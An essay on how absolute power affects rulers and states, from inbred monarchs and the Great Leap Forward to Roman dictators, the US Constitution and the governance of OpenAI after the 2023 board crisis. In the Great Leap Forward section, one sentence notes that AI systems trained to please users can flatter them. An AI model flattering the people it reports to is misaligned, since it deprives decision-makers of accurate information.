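Like Leopold II, most well-known tyrants are remembered partly because they were so extreme. Suppose 200 rulers have held power without real limits, and ten of them became tyrants. Someone who read only those ten rulers' biographies would find absolute power in every one and might conclude that it makes people tyrants. The other 190 rulers had it too, but few people read about them. The reader would also miss cruel men who needed a parliament's consent for every tax, since they could not do enough harm to become famous.

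Many famous tyrants also fought their way to the top, so they may have been unusually ruthless beforehand. Their effects are also hard to separate from those of the circumstances that brought them to power. Ottinger and Voigtländer make this point in *History's Masters* (2025) about Napoleon, who came from a modest family on a Mediterranean island. Economists try to avoid these problems by studying long lists of rulers, famous or not, and looking for differences between them that were not caused by ambition or circumstances.

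### Inbreeding and the ability of kings

Hereditary monarchy is closer to a lottery than most ways of choosing a ruler, because the crown usually went to the eldest son, whatever his ability or character. Ottinger and Voigtländer used this to study 339 reigns in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800.

They started from grades that Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer at MIT, published in 1913. Woods read histories and reference works and judged 123 of these rulers capable, 128 incapable and 88 neither. He tried to judge only their intellect, not their morals. He also graded how well each state did during the reign, considering its finances, armed forces, trade, law and order, territory, living conditions and international standing.

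The two sets of grades had a correlation of about 0.6, but a historian may call a king wise because his reign went well. A prosperous court might also educate its princes better. To find out whether able rulers caused success, Ottinger and Voigtländer needed what economists call an instrument, in this case something that made some rulers less able for reasons unrelated to the condition of their states.

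They used inbreeding as their instrument. European royal families had married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could damage their children's minds. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance, in per cent, that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. If the family has no earlier intermarriage, it is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of siblings.

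Carlos II of Spain had an inbreeding coefficient of 25.4. His parents were uncle and niece, and generations of earlier intermarriage had doubled the coefficient that their relationship alone would have produced. He began to talk at four and walk at eight, and Spain declined while he was king. Carlos III, who became king in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9. Woods called him enlightened and efficient, and Spain did well under him.

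Across all the rulers with known family trees, a one-standard-deviation increase in inbreeding lowered ability by about 0.31 standard deviations and Woods's grade for the state by about 0.25. If inbreeding affected the state only through the ruler's ability, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of ability, 0.8. The same calculation works for two outcomes that don't depend on Woods's judgement.

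| Outcome over a reign | One standard deviation more inbreeding | One standard deviation more ability |
|---|---|---|
| Woods's grade for the state | 0.25 standard deviations lower | 0.8 standard deviations higher |
| Land area | 5% smaller | 16% larger |
| Urban population | 4% smaller | 14% larger |

One standard deviation of ability is a little less than one step on Woods's three-step scale, so these are large effects.

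The division is valid only if inbreeding was linked to the state's performance solely through the ruler's ability. That would not hold if, for example, a dynasty in trouble married within the family to secure an ally, since the next king might then be more inbred and also inherit a weaker country. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a state's past poor performance did not predict a less able ruler. They also repeated the analysis using only the hidden inbreeding from earlier generations, leaving out how closely the ruler's own parents were related, and got similar or larger effects.

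Inbreeding could also have harmed states by leaving kings without heirs. This may have happened with Carlos II, whose death set off a struggle over the Spanish throne, but across the sample inbreeding did not significantly predict how many children a ruler had. More inbred rulers did tend to be less emotionally stable. In an exploratory calculation, about three-quarters of inbreeding's effect on states came through intellect and much less through temperament. The method is therefore better at showing that rulers' personal qualities mattered than at showing which ones did.

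### Kings with and without parliaments

Ottinger and Voigtländer also scored the limits on each monarch from 1 to 7, based on conditions five to ten years before the reign began. They counted a ruler as constrained if the score was above 4, which means substantial limits on royal authority. Among unconstrained rulers, a one-standard-deviation increase in ability increased territory by about 14% and urban population by about 16%. Among constrained rulers, the effect was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

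In England before 1600, the link between a monarch's ability and the state's success was about as strong as in France or Spain. After 1600, as parliament gained power, the link disappeared.

The result for constrained rulers is less certain than the main one. Inbreeding is a weak instrument for separating the two groups, and the simple correlation between ability and urban population was no smaller among constrained rulers than among unconstrained ones. A second measure of constraint, how often parliaments met, gave results similar to the first.

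If the finding is right, a strong parliament protects a country from a foolish king but also limits what a very able one can achieve. That loss doesn't seem to have been large. Urban populations grew roughly 20% more in constrained reigns than in unconstrained ones with a ruler of average ability, although that estimate is imprecise.

This bears on proposals to make powerful people more capable through education, better advisers or AI. More ability helped where rulers faced few constraints. But the effect of inbreeding came from the most inbred 30% of rulers, so the evidence mostly compares impaired kings with ordinary ones. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when an ordinary person becomes extraordinarily capable. Woods also left morals out of his assessments, so a king counted as capable in this study could have been kind or cruel.

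A state's success is also different from its people's welfare. Abler rulers gained urban population mostly by taking land that already had towns, while the towns inside their existing borders grew no faster. A captured town counts as a success for the conqueror even if the siege harmed its inhabitants. Woods did consider living conditions and political liberty, but he combined them with armies and prestige in a single grade.

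Subjects probably still gained something from abler rulers, who fought fewer foreign wars, though they won more of their battles, and kept better law and order. In six states with usable figures, income per person grew about 0.2 percentage points a year faster under a ruler one standard deviation abler. The average growth rate at the time was roughly the same size, but income figures this old involve a lot of guesswork.

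### When leaders die in office

Modern leaders rarely inherit their posts, so Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied changes of leader caused by deaths in office. Coups and elections often follow economic crises, but a fatal heart attack can happen at any time. If growth changes more than usual after such deaths, the leaders must have been affecting it.

Between 1945 and 2000, 77 national leaders died in office from natural causes or accidents. Jones and Olken had economic growth figures for 57 of these deaths, and compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. Because growth rates vary anyway, they calculated a ratio, *J*, of the variation in these changes to the variation that chance alone would produce. *J* should be about 1 if leaders don't matter, but it was 1.31.

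The ratio also gives the size of the effect. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, one standard deviation of leader quality changes annual growth by

σ × √((*J* − 1) / *T*)

where σ is the usual year-to-year variation in growth, about 6 percentage points, and *T* is the five years on each side of the death. This comes to about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is enormous for one person's influence on a national economy.

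Almost all of the effect came from autocrats. For the 29 autocrats who died, *J* was 1.62, which implies an effect of 2.1 points a year. For 22 democratic leaders, *J* was exactly 1.00. Among autocrats, the effect was clearest in countries without political parties, and Jones and Olken found none where parties existed. Only nine autocrats ruled without parties, which is a very small sample, and 22 democrats are too few to rule out a modest effect. Still, the pattern matches the one among European monarchs, even though the method, period and measure of success differ.

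A few of the changes were large. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong in the years with data and by 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, income per person shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4% a year. In many other cases, growth hardly changed.

On average, growth neither rose nor fell when a leader died, because the effects of good and bad autocrats roughly cancelled out. Jones and Olken point out that democratic limits might have prevented Machel's policies but might also have blocked those of Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. The average doesn't show that autocracy is harmless, because an autocrat's successor usually ruled under much the same system.

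They also tested Acton's saying directly. If power steadily corrupts, the death of a man who has ruled for thirty years should bring more improvement than the death of one who has ruled for three. Neither tenure nor age predicted the change in growth, among autocrats or other leaders. This is weak evidence against the idea that rulers generally get worse with time, because a sample of 57 deaths could easily hide a moderate trend, and an economy can grow under a ruler who is becoming crueller.

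### A bandit who expects to stay

Some unchecked rulers might govern tolerably well even if they care only about themselves. The economist Mancur Olson got his explanation for this from reading about Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily but suppressed other robbers. Most people in his territory seem to have preferred him to the roaming bands. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) calls a ruler like Feng a stationary bandit. Unlike a roving bandit, who takes everything and leaves, a stationary bandit wants his victims to have something worth taxing next year, so he leaves them part of what they produce and protects them from other thieves.

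This works only if the ruler expects to stay in power. Suppose he takes a third of all income. A mill in his territory earns its owner $300 a year, so the ruler collects $100 a year in tax from it. He could instead seize the mill and sell it for $1,000. He could also spend $600 on a road that would raise his subjects' incomes by $150 a year, of which he would get $50.

| Choice | Ruler's return over 1 year | Ruler's return over 20 years |
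|---|---|---|
| Tax the mill | $100 | $2,000 |
| Seize and sell the mill | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Build the road for $600 | $50, a loss of $550 | $1,000, a gain of $400 |

A ruler who expects to last a year steals the mill and builds nothing, while one who expects to last twenty years may be just as greedy but protects the mill and builds the road, provided he is also patient. If he discounts future money at 8% a year, twenty years of tax on the mill are worth only about $980 to him today, which is less than he would gain by seizing it.

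So insecurity can make a greedy ruler worse, just as it led leaders who liked control to sabotage their groups in Maner and Mead's experiments. Selectorate theory explains a ruler's conduct by how many supporters he needs. Olson explains it by how long the ruler expects to stay in power and how much of the country's income he takes.

Olson did not think this made autocracy a good system. His ruler still sets taxes at whatever rate brings in the most money, and may spend it on palaces and wars. He also spends too little on public works. If he takes a third of all income, he gains from a project only if it raises incomes by at least three times its cost, so he would refuse to spend $100 on a bridge worth $250 to his subjects. And since nobody can hold an absolute ruler to a promise, people who fear confiscation will invest less even if he never intends it. Olson wrote that history offers no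 example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

Mancur Olson compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have protection and water. The comparison is more worrying than reassuring, because a rancher's care for a cow depends on how much she earns him. A ruler who can live off oil revenue needs productive subjects much less.

The theory also assumes that rulers want money and know how to get it. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits who behaved nothing like profit-maximizers. Both expected to rule for life, yet they presided over famines that killed millions of the people whose work paid for their armies. A ruler secure enough to ignore his subjects' anger can also pursue an ideology even when it harms them.

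### Long years in office

In *The Dictator Effect*, a draft of a later article, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012) tested whether countries do worse the longer a ruler stays in office, using data from 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. After allowing for investment, schooling, trade and several other influences, they found that each extra year in office was associated with annual growth about 0.13 percentage points lower. Over 20 years this adds up to 2.6 points, more than the sample's average growth in income per person of 1.6% a year. Longer tenure was also associated with higher inflation and weaker democratic institutions.

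They suggest two reasons. An ageing dictator has fewer years left, so in Olson's terms he may turn back into a roving bandit. He may also fall into what they call a disinformation trap. Subordinates hesitate to bring bad news to a man who can ruin them, and because he knows this, he can't trust their good news either. Over time he replaces independent colleagues with relatives and flatterers, and his decisions get worse. The published version, *The dictator effect* (2014), drops the emphasis on the dictator's dwindling years and adds a "winner effect", meaning that years of success change his personality. Only the winner effect is a change effect, and growth figures can't distinguish it from the other explanations.

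These findings may not show that tenure causes the decline. Papaioannou and van Zanden assumed that the economy does not affect how long a ruler stays in office. But a new ruler is more likely to stay in power if the first years go well, and unusually good growth tends to fall back to normal whatever the ruler does. Rulers who need prosperity to stay in power will also lose it when growth ends. Because of this selection effect, those still in office after two decades may mostly be men who can hold on through repression while the country gets poorer.

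They found the decline in young states but not in those with a long history of government, and found no clear sign of it among oil producers. The decline is also hard to reconcile with Jones and Olken's results, because growth should then have recovered more strongly after the deaths of long-serving autocrats. Both results could be right if a long reign damages institutions that a successor can't quickly repair. Otherwise, the worldwide evidence from deaths deserves somewhat more weight on this point, because illness and accidents ended those reigns at roughly random times.

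### The Great Leap Forward

The disinformation trap did its greatest known damage in China. Mao had led the country for only nine years when he launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958, and already hardly anyone could safely contradict him. A year earlier, the Communist Party had invited criticism and then punished more than half a million people as "rightists".

The Great Leap Forward was supposed to make China an industrial power within a few years. The party merged farms into enormous communes and sent millions of farmers to build dams and smelt steel in backyard furnaces. It also promised record harvests. Officials who reported honest figures looked like failures or doubters next to neighbours who lied, so the claims kept growing. By the end of 1958 the government had announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the true figure was about 200 million.

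The false reports caused harm by raising procurement, the grain that villages had to hand over to the state. A village that harvests 100 tonnes and hands over a quarter keeps 75. If its officials report 180 tonnes, the state takes 45 and the village keeps only 55. Statistics that China published after Mao's death show the same pattern nationally. In 1957 the state took about 25% of the harvest. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, and the state took about 40%, though it sold some of this back to villages. It also exported about 4 million tonnes of grain that year.

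In early 1959 Mao acknowledged that officials were exaggerating harvests, and in April he wrote to rural officials urging them to set realistic targets. But when procurement fell short, he also accepted reports that villagers were hiding grain, which explained the shortfall without calling the false harvest figures into question. Officials searched homes and beat people to make them reveal stores that often didn't exist.

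In July 1959 party leaders met at Lushan, partly to correct the mistakes of the Great Leap Forward. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, had visited villages and doubted the harvest figures. He wrote Mao a private letter that praised the Leap's achievements and then criticised the exaggeration. Mao circulated the letter and denounced him. The party dismissed Peng as minister, condemned three other senior men who had shared his criticisms, and later punished some three million people as "right opportunists". After that, an official who reported hunger risked looking like Peng's ally.

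The worst of the famine followed. In Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan province where about a million people died, officials blocked the roads to keep starving villagers from leaving and intercepted thousands of written appeals for help. The government did not begin to cut procurement and import grain in earnest until 1961.

Estimates of the deaths between 1958 and 1962 range from about 15 million to 55 million, and many demographers put them at around 30 million. The journalist Yang Jisheng estimated 36 million, and the historian Frank Dikötter at least 45 million. The estimates differ because many deaths went unregistered and because researchers have to decide how many people would have died anyway. In a population of about 650 million, raising the assumed normal death rate by one per thousand lowers the estimate of famine deaths by about 2.6 million over four years.

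### Error and malice

Leopold's agents took hostages and burned villages to force people to collect rubber. Mao, by contrast, gained nothing from farmers' deaths, and there is no good evidence that he set out to starve them. Dikötter quotes him as telling a meeting in March 1959 that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill, but other scholars reply that he was talking about cutting the number of industrial projects.

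Much of the early disaster looks like error. With accurate figures in the autumn of 1958, the government would probably have taken less grain, even if its leaders had been no kinder. The economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared calculated that China still grew enough food in 1959 to prevent mass starvation. They also found that more people died in rural areas that produced more food per person, the opposite of what a crop failure alone would cause. They blame a rigid system that set each area's quota in advance and could not adjust when the harvest fell short.

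Mao was still to blame for the error, because he had punished the people who might have corrected him. He did so again at Lushan after a colleague told him about the problem, and from then on his conduct was at least reckless. Even if he did not want anyone to die, he was responsible for policies that he had good reason to think were failing. Some local officials went further and knowingly let people starve to protect their own careers.

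None of the four explanations for corruption fully covers this case, because much of the harm came from how Mao's power affected other people. It gave millions of officials an incentive to lie. James Kung and Shuo Chen found that provincial leaders one step below full membership of the party's Central Committee took more grain than those who were already full members, presumably because they still had a promotion to win. A more honest or intelligent ruler with the same control over everyone's career would still have received false reports, unless he made it safe to tell the truth. Replacing the officials with AI systems would not necessarily solve the problem, since systems trained to please their users can flatter them too.

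Parliaments, courts and newspapers are therefore useful even to a ruler who means well. The economist Amartya Sen argued that India avoided famine on this scale after independence largely because its newspapers and opposition parties could embarrass the government into acting. The press and opposition could also inform the government that people were hungry, which Chinese officials had strong reasons to hide.

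## Constitutions designed for untrustworthy rulers

People who set up an office rarely know who will hold it fifty years later. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume passed on a rule he credited to earlier political writers. It held that anyone designing the checks in a government should suppose every man a knave who cares only about his private interest, and arrange the checks so that this interest leads him to serve the public. Without such checks, Hume wrote, people's only security is the good will of their rulers, which is no security at all. Alexander Hamilton, who helped win support for the United States Constitution, took the maxim directly from Hume.

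Hume called the maxim that every man must be supposed a knave true in politics but "false in fact". He reasoned that concern for their honour keeps most people decent in private life but restrains them less when they act as a group, because their own party will approve of whatever helps it. A councillor who would never cheat a neighbour, for example, might route a noisy road through villages that vote for the other side. Assemblies also decide by majority, so one in which 51 of 100 members are selfish can act as if all of them were.

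### Planning without knowing who will govern

The maxim is a rule for deciding under uncertainty. Suppose that one in 20 treasurers would steal $200,000 from a charity if they could sign cheques alone, and nobody can tell which ones. The expected loss is $10,000 per treasurer. If requiring a second signature costs $2,000 over a treasurer's term and prevents the theft, the charity should require it, even though 19 in 20 treasurers would have stolen nothing.

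If a share *q* of officeholders would do damage *L*, a check that prevents the damage is worth having whenever *qL* > *c*, where *c* is the burden the check imposes. When an officeholder could start a war, *L* is so large that a check can be worthwhile even if almost every holder of that office is decent.

James Madison, in *Federalist No. 51*, proposed to make officeholders restrain one another. He published the essay in February 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the new Constitution. "If men were angels, no government would be necessary", he wrote. Since they are not, he argued, each branch's members need legal powers to resist the other branches and selfish reasons to use them. A president who enjoys his authority will veto a bill that takes it away, even if he doesn't care about the Constitution. Madison also warned that presidents and judges would be independent in name only if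 the legislature controlled their pay.

Hume's own example of such a balance relied on patronage. The House of Commons controlled the government's money, so it could have gradually taken over the king's powers. Hume thought it held back because many members hoped for offices that only the Crown could give. His opponents called this influence corruption. He replied that the British constitution could not survive without some of it, though he did not defend outright bribes.

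He also saw that it is harder to limit one person than an assembly. Unusually ambitious or able members make up a small part of a large assembly, so a designer can predict roughly how it will behave. A single king or minister might be timid or fiercely ambitious, and an amount of power that is safe with one may be too much for the next. The hereditary monarchs Ottinger and Voigtländer studied varied in this way. Some were capable, and others could barely speak.

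### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic sometimes needed to give one person great power, and tried to make this safe by limiting how long he held it. Normally, two consuls elected each year shared the highest office, and either could block the other. In an emergency the Senate, a council of leading politicians, usually asked a consul to name a dictator. Nobody could campaign for the post, and the consul generally chose a man who had already held high office.

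A Roman consul named a dictator for a stated task, such as fighting a war, putting down unrest or holding elections while the consuls were away. The dictator outranked every other official, and 24 attendants with rods and axes walked ahead of him, twice as many as a consul had. He was expected to resign as soon as he finished the task, or after six months at the latest. The consuls and other officials stayed in their posts under him, and the Senate kept control of public money.

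Roman tradition records about 85 dictatorships between 501 and 202 BC, and no reliable source describes a dictator who used the office to seize power permanently. The most famous, Cincinnatus, supposedly left his plough in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned on the sixteenth day. The historian Livy told this story more than four centuries later, and much of it may be legend. The evidence is better for Marcus Fabius Buteo, whom the Romans appointed in 216 BC to refill the Senate after Hannibal's army killed many of its members. Livy writes that Buteo enrolled 177 new senators and stepped down at once.

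This record is impressive, but it includes many easy cases. By the third century BC, dictators often had nothing to do except hold an election, which took a few weeks and gave them little reason to stay in office. The record shows that brief, narrow power did not usually turn Roman nobles into tyrants, but not what they would have done with unlimited power for years.

Livy also describes a dictator who exceeded his task. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius became dictator to hammer a nail into a temple wall, a ritual that the Romans hoped would end a plague, but he started to raise an army for a war instead. The tribunes, officials whom the common people elected to protect them, opposed him until he resigned, and one prosecuted him the following year. Even if Livy's details are wrong, Romans evidently thought that other officials could stop such a dictator.

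### Sulla and Caesar

After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictators for 120 years. Their wars were now mostly overseas and too long for a dictator's six-month term, so the Senate extended generals' commands instead. In his *Discourses on Livy*, Niccolò Machiavelli argued that these long commands destroyed the Republic and that the dictatorship had never harmed it while the Romans appointed dictators by the proper procedure.

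In 82 BC the general Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war and occupied Rome. Both consuls were dead, and the popular assembly passed a law that made him dictator with no time limit so that he could write laws and restore the state. Sulla published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. According to the Greek historian Appian, the early lists named about 40 senators and 1,600 men from the next rank of society.

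Sulla gave up the dictatorship within about three years and died as a private citizen in 78 BC. Even a ruthless man may give up absolute power, but no rule forced Sulla to. He could retire safely because his enemies were dead or in exile and he had settled tens of thousands of his former soldiers on land across Italy.

Julius Caesar first became dictator in 49 BC, held elections and resigned after eleven days. He was dictator again from 48 BC, received a ten-year term in 46 BC and became dictator for life early in 44 BC. A group of senators murdered him that March, and the Romans then abolished the office.

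| Condition | Until 202 BC | Under Sulla and Caesar |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A consul named someone else, usually at the Senate's request | New laws suited the man whose army controlled the city |
| Task | One war, election or ritual | Remaking the state |
| Time limit | Six months | None for Sulla; for Caesar, eventually life |
| Soldiers | Mostly farmers called up for a campaign | Often poor men who served for years and relied on their general for land |
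| Other politicians | Officials of similar standing who could resist | Dead, in exile or dependent on the winner |
| Leaving office | Honour, and a career among equals | Risky unless the dictator had crushed his enemies |

The change in the army probably mattered most. A dictator in 300 BC commanded farmers who wanted to go home for the harvest and had no reason to help him keep his post. Sulla's men had followed him for years, and he could give them land that the Senate might have refused. Once soldiers were willing to fight fellow Romans for their general, the six-month limit on a dictatorship worked only if the general chose to respect it.

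Leaving power had also become dangerous. Caesar's opponents talked of prosecuting him once he gave up his command in Gaul, where he had fought for most of the 50s BC. Historians disagree about how serious the threat was, but it would have given even a moderate man a reason to keep power. The possibility of a trial had helped to keep earlier dictators honest, but it works less well when a ruler can avoid the trial by refusing to leave.

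### The United States Constitution

The Americans who drafted the Constitution in 1787 knew this history, and they divided power permanently instead of providing for a dictator. Congress makes laws and controls spending, the president carries out the laws and commands the armed forces, and the courts judge cases against both. Members of the House of Representatives serve two years, presidents four and senators six, so voters who are angry one year can't easily replace everyone at once.

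A simple majority of the House can impeach a president, or bring formal charges. The Senate then holds a trial and can remove the president by a two-thirds vote. The House impeached Andrew Johnson in 1868, Bill Clinton in 1998 and Donald Trump in 2019 and 2021, and the Senate acquitted them every time, Johnson by a single vote. Richard Nixon resigned in 1974 after learning that too few senators from his own party would vote to acquit him, so the threat of removal can force a president out without a conviction.

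These votes also show a weakness in Madison's plan. He expected members of Congress to defend the powers of Congress, but many care more about their party. In 2021, 57 senators voted to convict Trump, only seven of them Republicans, and conviction failed by ten votes. Hume's remark that people will go to greater lengths for a party than for themselves fits that result better than Madison's essay does.

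The US Constitution originally set no limit on how many terms a president could serve. George Washington retired after two, mainly because he was tired of the job, and later presidents turned his example into a custom. Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880, but his party refused to nominate him. Theodore Roosevelt sought one in 1912 and lost the election. Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom by winning a third term in 1940, with much of the world at war, and he won a fourth in 1944. The Twenty-second Amendment, which became law in 1951, bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

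Parties and voters enforced the two-term custom for 144 years without any legal penalty. It failed, like the Roman limit, when a popular leader and an emergency coincided. But the United States still had courts, elections and an army that obeyed them, which Rome did not, so Americans could turn the custom into law soon after Roosevelt's death.

Hamilton argued against term limits in *Federalist No. 72*. He thought presidents who could not be re-elected would have less reason to behave well, and that greedy ones would grab what they could before they left. The Brazilian mayors in their last permitted term behaved much as he predicted. A term limit helps if long tenure makes people worse, but can do harm if the hope of re-election keeps them honest.

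| Device | Explanation it mainly answers | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month limit, two-term limit | Change | Power has less time to alter the holder | A last term removes the reward of re-election |
| Stated task, divided powers | Release | The holder has fewer ways to act on a bad motive | Loyalty to a party or general can reunite the powers |
| Naming by a consul, election, Senate approval of appointees | Selection | Other people judge the candidate first | Candidates can hide their motives |
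| Prosecution, impeachment, re-election | Incentive | Misconduct becomes costly | Someone has to be willing to impose the cost |

Most of the devices work in more than one way. Divided powers also weaken the incentive to abuse office, because a president who expects a court to overturn an illegal order gains less by giving it. A short term of office reduces the damage a badly chosen ruler can do. Designers who don't know which explanation is right therefore have good reason to combine several devices, even though some of the devices conflict with each other.

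### When distrust makes people worse

The economist Bruno Frey (1997) objected to the whole approach in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*. Many people pay taxes and keep promises because they think it is right. If the law treats them as suspects, Frey argued, they may stop thinking of honesty as their own responsibility and do only what inspectors can check. Economists call this crowding out. He cited evidence that people evade less tax in Swiss cantons with more direct democracy, where citizens have more say over taxes and spending. But those cantons may also differ in other ways.

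*The Cost of Price Incentives*, which Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee published the same year, describes a Swiss survey of residents near a proposed nuclear waste site. When asked whether they would accept the site, 50.8% agreed, but only 24.6% agreed when they were also offered compensation. The offer seems to have led residents to see acceptance as a bad deal rather than a civic duty. This is evidence that money can weaken a sense of duty, but the offer didn't imply that anyone was dishonest.

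Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested the effects of distrust in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They gave one player, the agent, 120 points and another, the principal, none. The agent could hand over any number of points, and the principal received two points for each one given. The principal could first either leave the agent free to choose or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the experiment. Agents stated how much they would give in each case.

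| Minimum | Average given when the principal imposed it | Average given when the principal left the agent free | Principals who imposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 26% |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 29% |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 | 48% |

Principals who imposed the lowest minimum received about 24 points on average, while those who trusted the agent received about 50. The minimum stopped a few agents from giving nothing, but many others took it as a sign of distrust and gave far less than they otherwise would have. The highest minimum did little harm, because the extra points it forced selfish agents to give nearly made up for what the generous ones held back.

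In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 students in total. They mostly found smaller hidden costs than the original experiment had, and these usually did not outweigh the benefits of control. So people sometimes resent control, but the original experiment probably exaggerates how much a principal loses by using it.

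Who imposes the control also matters. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, agents gave considerably more when the rules set the minimum than when a principal chose the same minimum. Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found in *Legitimacy of Control* (2011) that people reacted less badly to control that wasn't aimed at them alone, or that protected something belonging to the principal. A constitution's limits usually meet both conditions, because they apply to every president and protect money and powers that belong to the public. A new president therefore has little reason to take them as an insult.

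The charity's calculation can include the objection. If the second signature makes each honest treasurer work less well, at a cost of *d*, the check is worth having when

*qL* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*d*

With the earlier figures, the charity still gains unless each honest treasurer's lost effort costs more than about $8,400. Frey's objection is therefore strongest where the possible damage is small and good will matters a lot, as when a hospital makes nurses account for every pair of gloves. It is much weaker for offices whose holders could start a war or a famine. Being checked can also make people behave better, as Rus found when she told leaders they would have to explain how they had divided the lottery tickets.

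Still, Frey's point shows a limit to what rules can do. The tribunes who opposed Manlius and the senators who abandoned Nixon had to choose to use their powers, and no document could make them. If constant suspicion drove public-spirited people out of office, fewer people would be willing to enforce the rules against a real knave.

### The OpenAI board

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified in 2026 that the founders had not wanted any one person to control artificial general intelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), "no matter how good their intents are" (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). A nonprofit board controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive. Most directors were independent and held no shares, so they would not lose money if they slowed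 the company down.

On 17 November 2023 four directors used this power. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman.

The directors later gave more detail in court. Helen Toner described a pattern of behaviour, rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Tasha McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what he told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman rejected these accounts, called himself honest, criticised how the board had handled his removal and spoke of "misunderstandings".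 "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

The directors lost control within days. Good Morning America recounts that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow them, according to a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Sutskever changed sides and later said he was trying to save the company. Four days after dismissing Altman, OpenAI agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

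Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, testified that Altman had at times been deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). But she also worked for his return, and has said that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding that Altman be reinstated and said his company had tried to stabilise OpenAI, according to ABC7 News. A lawyer for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, called Nadella instrumental in Altman's return.

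The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary that attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the old board had stated its reasons accurately and acted within its powers. It also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and that the directors had acted hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Toner and McCauley replied that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable, according to Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024).

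Those who believe the directors will conclude that employees and investors overrode a legitimate check, while those who believe Altman may conclude that the same people saved the company from a rash board. On both accounts, the board's power depended on people who could take their skills and money elsewhere. Like the Senate that faced Sulla, the directors had legal authority that others had the means to ignore. California Insider quotes Altman as saying that the board could legally fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", and that this was its own kind of governance failure.

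Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing AI business, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose and asked the court to remove Altman. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it never decided whether the accusation was true (Fortune, 2026).

### Control of OpenAI since the reversal

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must warn the Attorney General at least 21 days before it agrees to give up its sole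 right to appoint directors.

Delaware's attorney general obtained similar promises, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The chair of the safety committee can attend the company's board meetings but can't serve on the board. These rules mainly address incentives, since they are meant to ensure that at least a few people have the power to stop a release and no duty to protect profits.

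Critics doubt that enough of the overseers are independent. According to the *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment by campaigners, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, considers the agreement stronger than earlier proposals but thinks directors on both boards will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

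Under OpenAI's rules, Altman, as chief executive, or someone he designates still makes the first decision about whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group assesses its risks. The safety committee can overrule that decision, but its members have to learn of a problem in time and be willing to act. The dismissed board complained that it couldn't rely on what management told it, and a committee with the same problem might never know when to use its veto.

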